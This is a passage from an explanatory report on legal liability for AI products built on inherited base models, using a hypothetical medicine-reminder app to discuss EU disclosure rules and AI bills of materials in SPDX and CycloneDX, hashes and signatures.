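The start date complicates claims about base models. FormReader Home went on sale in January 2027, but Alder and Kimi K2.5 came out in 2026. The previous directive still governs products that were on the market before the start date, and Januschewsky notes that lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software. A court may have to decide whether a claim against Alder's developer depends on Alder's release date or the app's. For the next few years, customers will probably have a clearer case against the company that sold them the product than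 against the developer of its base model.

Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five with no visible progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, in time to cover the customer in Munich. According to Januschewsky, Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A customer in Vienna might have to rely on the old law until parliament passes a new one.

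The national versions differ on disclosure. Freeman and colleagues found that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to create a new document from information it already has. Finland's draft limits orders to how a company presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. A customer might therefore get a list of the app's components in Denmark but only the raw files in Finland.

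In the United States, the same customer would normally sue under state product liability law. The maker of a defective component can be liable there too, but courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, and the customer would have no equivalent of the EU's presumptions for technically complex cases. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Congress has not enacted their proposal, which concerns misuse, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, and doesn't fit an inherited error in copying doses well.

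### Disclosure as evidence

Detailed records of a model's lineage help to show which company should pay for an injury. If FormReader's company recorded that it used Alder 8B, version 2.1, with a checksum of the files, it can run the label through the original model. If Alder also turns "0.5 mg" into "5 mg", the company has good evidence for recovering some of the compensation from Alder's developer. If Alder copies the dose correctly, the developer has good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the error. Without the exact version, neither company can prove much, and the one that sold the app has to pay all the compensation.

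A company's lawyer might still advise against publishing those records. An injured customer could quote the testing gaps listed in FormReader's full statement to make a claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. Publishing the gaps wouldn't protect the company much, because under the directive a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. People injured by other products built on Alder would also learn from the public lineage that FormReader's customers might have the same complaint.

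The lawyer has a point, but it is weaker under the directive. The customer doesn't have to prove carelessness, so an admission that the company skipped a test matters less than it would in a negligence case. Leaving the admission out of the model card also doesn't keep it out of court, because a judge can order the company to hand over its internal test results. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries this can include messages to and from the company's own lawyers.

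Publishing makes it easier for people to discover that they have a claim. This is a real disadvantage for the company but one of the main benefits to everyone else. Courts order disclosure only after someone has been hurt, and they may restrict who sees trade secrets. If the company had named Alder publicly, a researcher who found the decimal error could have warned the company's customers before anyone took the wrong dose.

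Confidential disclosure may suit teacher models better than public disclosure, since publicly naming a teacher model can reveal that the developer breached its terms. Under Article 9, a judge can limit access to the document or the hearing, so the customer could learn about Quill without the company telling Quill's owner.

Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) advises businesses to keep detailed records, even though Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company with no record of its base model can't disclose one, but the customer can still rely on the photograph and the presumptions. The company would then have to pay, with no evidence for a claim against Alder's developer.

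## Bills of materials for AI models

To recover money from Alder's developer, FormReader's company would need a record of exactly which models went into its app. Ordinary software already has a standard format for such records, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a program's components with their versions, suppliers and licences. Governments and standards groups are now extending the format to AI models.

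### From a library to a model

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. Companies with software bills of materials (SBOMs) could search them to find which products contained an affected version, then install the patched one, while other companies had to search their systems or ask each supplier.

A library is easy to trace and replace because it remains a separate part of the program. Fine-tuning altered Alder throughout, so the company can't simply swap in a patched version. Quill contributed no weights. Heron is most like a library because the company left it frozen, but a new version would probably require retraining the projector.

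A model's name on the list is also weaker evidence of a flaw than a library's name. A program that includes the faulty version of Log4j contains the faulty code, even if it never runs it. Fine-tuning, however, may have removed Alder's flaw from FormReader. The company can use the list to choose which test to run, but it has to run the test to find out whether FormReader has the flaw.

The company could still publish the result in the same format. SPDX, one of the two main standards, defines entries for recording whether a known flaw affects a product or is under investigation. If the company tested for Alder's flaw and found it gone, recording that in an entry would save customers from repeating the test.

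### How SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's origins

The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, and the software security nonprofit OWASP created CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group added support for AI models and datasets to SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36, favouring information that real projects were likely to have.

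Both standards can record a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight in the file produces a different code, so a hash identifies an exact version more reliably than a name does.

| What the developer wants to record | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | `descendantOf` relationship | `ancestors`, under `pedigree` |
| Dataset | `trainedOn` relationship to a dataset's entry | `datasets`, pointing to an entry of type `data` |
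| Version | `packageVersion` | `version` |
| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` |
| "Encoder taken from" | `contains` relationship to the encoder's entry | Encoder nested inside the model's entry |
| "Distilled from" | No single relationship, but two can be combined | No dedicated field; free text |
| "Merged from" | Several ancestors, or a build record with several inputs | Several ancestors, with the method in free text |

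FormReader's company could record distillation in SPDX as two links: Quill `generates` a set of answers, and FormReader is `trainedOn` that set. Software that followed both links from Quill would find FormReader. This method fits DeepSeek-V4 less well, because the student model generated its own answers and the specialist teachers supplied only probabilities.

The ancestry entries are flexible but vague. `descendantOf` could describe a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy, so on its own it gives readers little more than "based on" does. Hugging Face's voluntary ancestry field distinguishes these cases. CycloneDX has a free-text `notes` field for the details, and the sample entry in its *AI Models and Model Cards* links to a separate file on how the base model was made. But software can't search for merges reliably if every developer describes them differently.

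Recording a model's ancestry is also optional in SPDX's *AI* profile. The profile's conformance rules do require each model's entry to list both its declared licence and the licence that the list's author concludes applies. This could expose the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face. If a developer relabels a Llama derivative as MIT, the list's author can record MIT as the declared licence and Meta's as the concluded one. But the author would first need to know that the model came from Llama, and the profile doesn't require that information to be recorded.

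*TAIBOM* (2025) criticises SPDX for treating datasets as static external files and CycloneDX for having no way to show how datasets relate to each other. It proposes signed entries that connect each dataset to the training settings and the finished system.

SPDX may become more precise in version 3.1. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first release candidate raised the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. The candidate came out for testing in January 2026, and SPDX (2026) warned that some features could change before the final release.

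### An entry for FormReader

This is how FormReader's company could list its model in CycloneDX, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "FormReader",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7d1e..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Alder 8B",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c04b..." }]
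    }],
    "notes": "Fine-tuned all of Alder's weights. Kept its tokenizer."
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "Heron",
    "version": "3",
    "description": "Vision encoder, left frozen.",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51fa..." }]
  }],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "form-answers" }] },
    "considerations": {
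      "technicalLimitations": [
        "Alder's refusal tests not repeated in Hindi.",
        "Heron's trouble with dense tables not retested."
      ]
    }
  }
},
{
  "bom-ref": "form-answers",
  "type": "data",
  "name": "Form answers",
  "description": "400,000 answers written by Quill 5 in June 2026."
}
```

Software can find Alder and Heron in this entry by name, version or hash. Quill appears only in a description, so a search of component names would miss it. The company could list Quill as an ancestor to make it easier to find, but readers might then think that FormReader contains Quill's weights.

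### What governments recommend

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that AI is a kind of software, so a software bill of materials (SBOM) should list models together with the data and other things they rely on. In June 2025, a group convened by CISA set out six uses for such lists, including responding to vulnerabilities and assessing the risks of open-source models.

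The same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a shared vision for AI lists. They followed it on 12 May 2026 with a set of minimum elements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends 50 elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several would help a reader trace a model's origins:

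- **Description.** This includes the model's lineage. The group's example covers earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation, so it is broader than the European Union's question about model dependencies.
- **Producer.** This can include every company involved in pretraining, post-training or fine-tuning. For Composer 2, a full answer would name Moonshot as well as Cursor.
- **Hash.** The author gives a hash of the weights or model file, or marks it as unknown if the file isn't available.
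- **Dataset provenance.** For synthetic data, this covers the methods used to create it. The group doesn't specifically request the name of the model that wrote it.

Lineage is only part of a free-text description, so a developer could fill in that element with a model's abilities and limitations without naming the parent model. The elements are also voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following them could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

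On 29 July 2026, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from 13 other countries published CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, CISA's document replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI. Organisations that buy software should request an SBOM, and those that develop it should produce one.

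This is advice to buyers rather than a condition for selling to a government. The G7's elements also don't include a country of origin, which the congressional committees wanted Cursor to show its customers. A buyer could often work out the country from the producer's name, but only if the supplier listed the base model's producer as well as itself. Buyers who need this information should require it in their contracts.

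Trent (2026) writes in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software in general, is turning software bills of materials (SBOMs) from good practice into a compliance document, and that it will apply in full from 11 December 2027. Trent's main concern is code that AI assistants add without anyone listing it. The Act's effect on the disclosure of inherited weights will depend largely on whether regulators treat a base model as a component that manufacturers have to list.

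### How complete the lists are

Most published evidence concerns lists that researchers generated rather than lists that developers published. The largest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects what it can from a model's public page, writes a CycloneDX list and scores the list's completeness out of 100.

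The average score was 54.31, and none was higher than 68.7. Even these scores make the lists look better than they are, because the tool awards 20 points for four basic format fields that every list had. The lists earned an average of about six of the 30 points available for information from the model card.

| Information | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
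| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |

Almost every list had some text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. Erfan and colleagues write that users need to know the base model, but they report no field for it. FormReader's company could apparently omit Alder without lowering its score on this measure.

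Some of the gaps probably come from the tool that generated the lists. None of the 97,940 lists had an entry for intended use, a standard part of model cards since Mitchell and colleagues proposed them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

Other tools read a developer's internal records as well as public pages. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) combine data from training software with descriptions written by a language model. They rated 124 entries from eight projects and judged 59% perfect and 32% good. Entries copied from structured records, such as training settings, were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details, and it often couldn't describe a model's limitations because the project files didn't document them.

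Developers keep releasing more tools that create bills of materials. In October 2026, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, which creates them from common model file formats. But a tool can't read a parent model's name from a file that doesn't contain it. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a large software company that could fill in only 40% of the fields automatically for models obtained from others. To complete the rest, it would have had to find the information by hand or ask the models' developers.

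### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a model, a bill of materials or both. Signing usually takes three steps:

1. The developer calculates a hash of the file.
2. The developer uses a private key, a secret number, to create a signature from the hash.
3. The customer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature, using a public key that the developer has published.

If the signature check succeeds, the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. This protects customers against an attacker who takes over an abandoned name on Hugging Face and uploads a different model, because the attacker doesn't have the original developer's key.

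A signature on a bill of materials doesn't prove that its contents are true. Huawei could sign Pangu Pro MoE and a bill of materials stating that it had trained the model from scratch, and both signatures would be valid even if the weights came from Qwen.

A model with a valid signature may still be unsuitable for its buyer. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that reads a model's CycloneDX bill of materials before letting the model run. The servers blocked a correctly signed model because of its licence. A company could use the same kind of check to block models derived from a particular model, if the bill of materials names it.

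Hashes can confirm some claims about ancestry. If FormReader's company supplied Heron as a separate, unchanged file, a customer could compare its hash with that of the public version. If the company packed Heron and Alder into one file, that file's hash would match neither model's, and the customer would have to extract Heron's weights and compare those. No hash can confirm the link to Alder, because the company changed Alder's weights.

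Erfan and colleagues describe two systems for recording a model's ancestry during training. AIBoMGen creates and signs a list, and Atlas uses protected hardware and public logs to record how the model was made. Such a system could record the hash of the starting weights before the first training step, which would make a false account harder to invent later. But a developer trying to hide the use of Qwen could change one weight before the recording began. The hash would then no longer match Alibaba's file, although the model would be practically identical. A statistical test like the one Ruichong Zhang ran on Pangu would still reveal the link.

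### Cost, secrecy and false entries

Small companies may not have time to keep these lists. A machine learning engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that start-ups "usually deprioritize documentation" and that the engineer then had to spend a lot of time explaining things to colleagues. Pepe and colleagues argue that having no list can cost far more. They estimate a direct loss of €26.2 million for a hypothetical medical company, but this figure is not evidence of what real companies lose.

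The entries most useful for tracing flaws are easy to record during training. A training script has to identify Alder's file to load it, so it can save the name, version and hash automatically. Recovering these details two years later may be impossible. Testing which of Alder's flaws remain takes much more work, but the company should do that whether or not it keeps a list.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason not to publish a full list, though a company can share one privately with customers or regulators. The company can also identify an unreleased model by its hash alone. If a lab built two products from the same secret base model and included its hash in both lists, customers of one product would know to check for a flaw found in the other. The EU's public summary doesn't let them do this. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, but competitors would learn that the products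 share a base.

Hashes don't help a company that is reluctant to name a teacher model because of that model's terms of use. If FormReader's company names Quill in a list it sends to every customer, Quill's owner will probably see it.

False entries are harder to prevent than missing ones. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes a framework that combines a field for the declared base model with security evidence, such as a check that the model's files match their expected hashes. The hash check can detect a damaged or replaced file, but not a false statement about which base model the developer used. Detecting that requires a provenance test, and outsiders can't run the strongest of these tests on a closed model such as Composer 2.

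A signature still makes a false entry riskier for the company that wrote it. If FormReader's company signed a list that left out Alder, it couldn't easily claim later that someone else had altered the document. If a court ordered the company to disclose its training records, an injured customer's lawyer could compare them with the list.

An accurate list is useful only if someone checks it. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) presents knowing what is inside software as only the beginning. It covers a podcast in which Allan Friedman, a pioneer of SBOMs, discussed what organisations should do with them. The G7 group recommends connecting AI lists to vulnerability scanners and security warnings. For FormReader, someone would have to publish Alder's decimal error in a form that software can match to "Alder 8B, version 2.1". The company could then receive an automatic alert and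 test its medicine reminders before a customer took the wrong dose.
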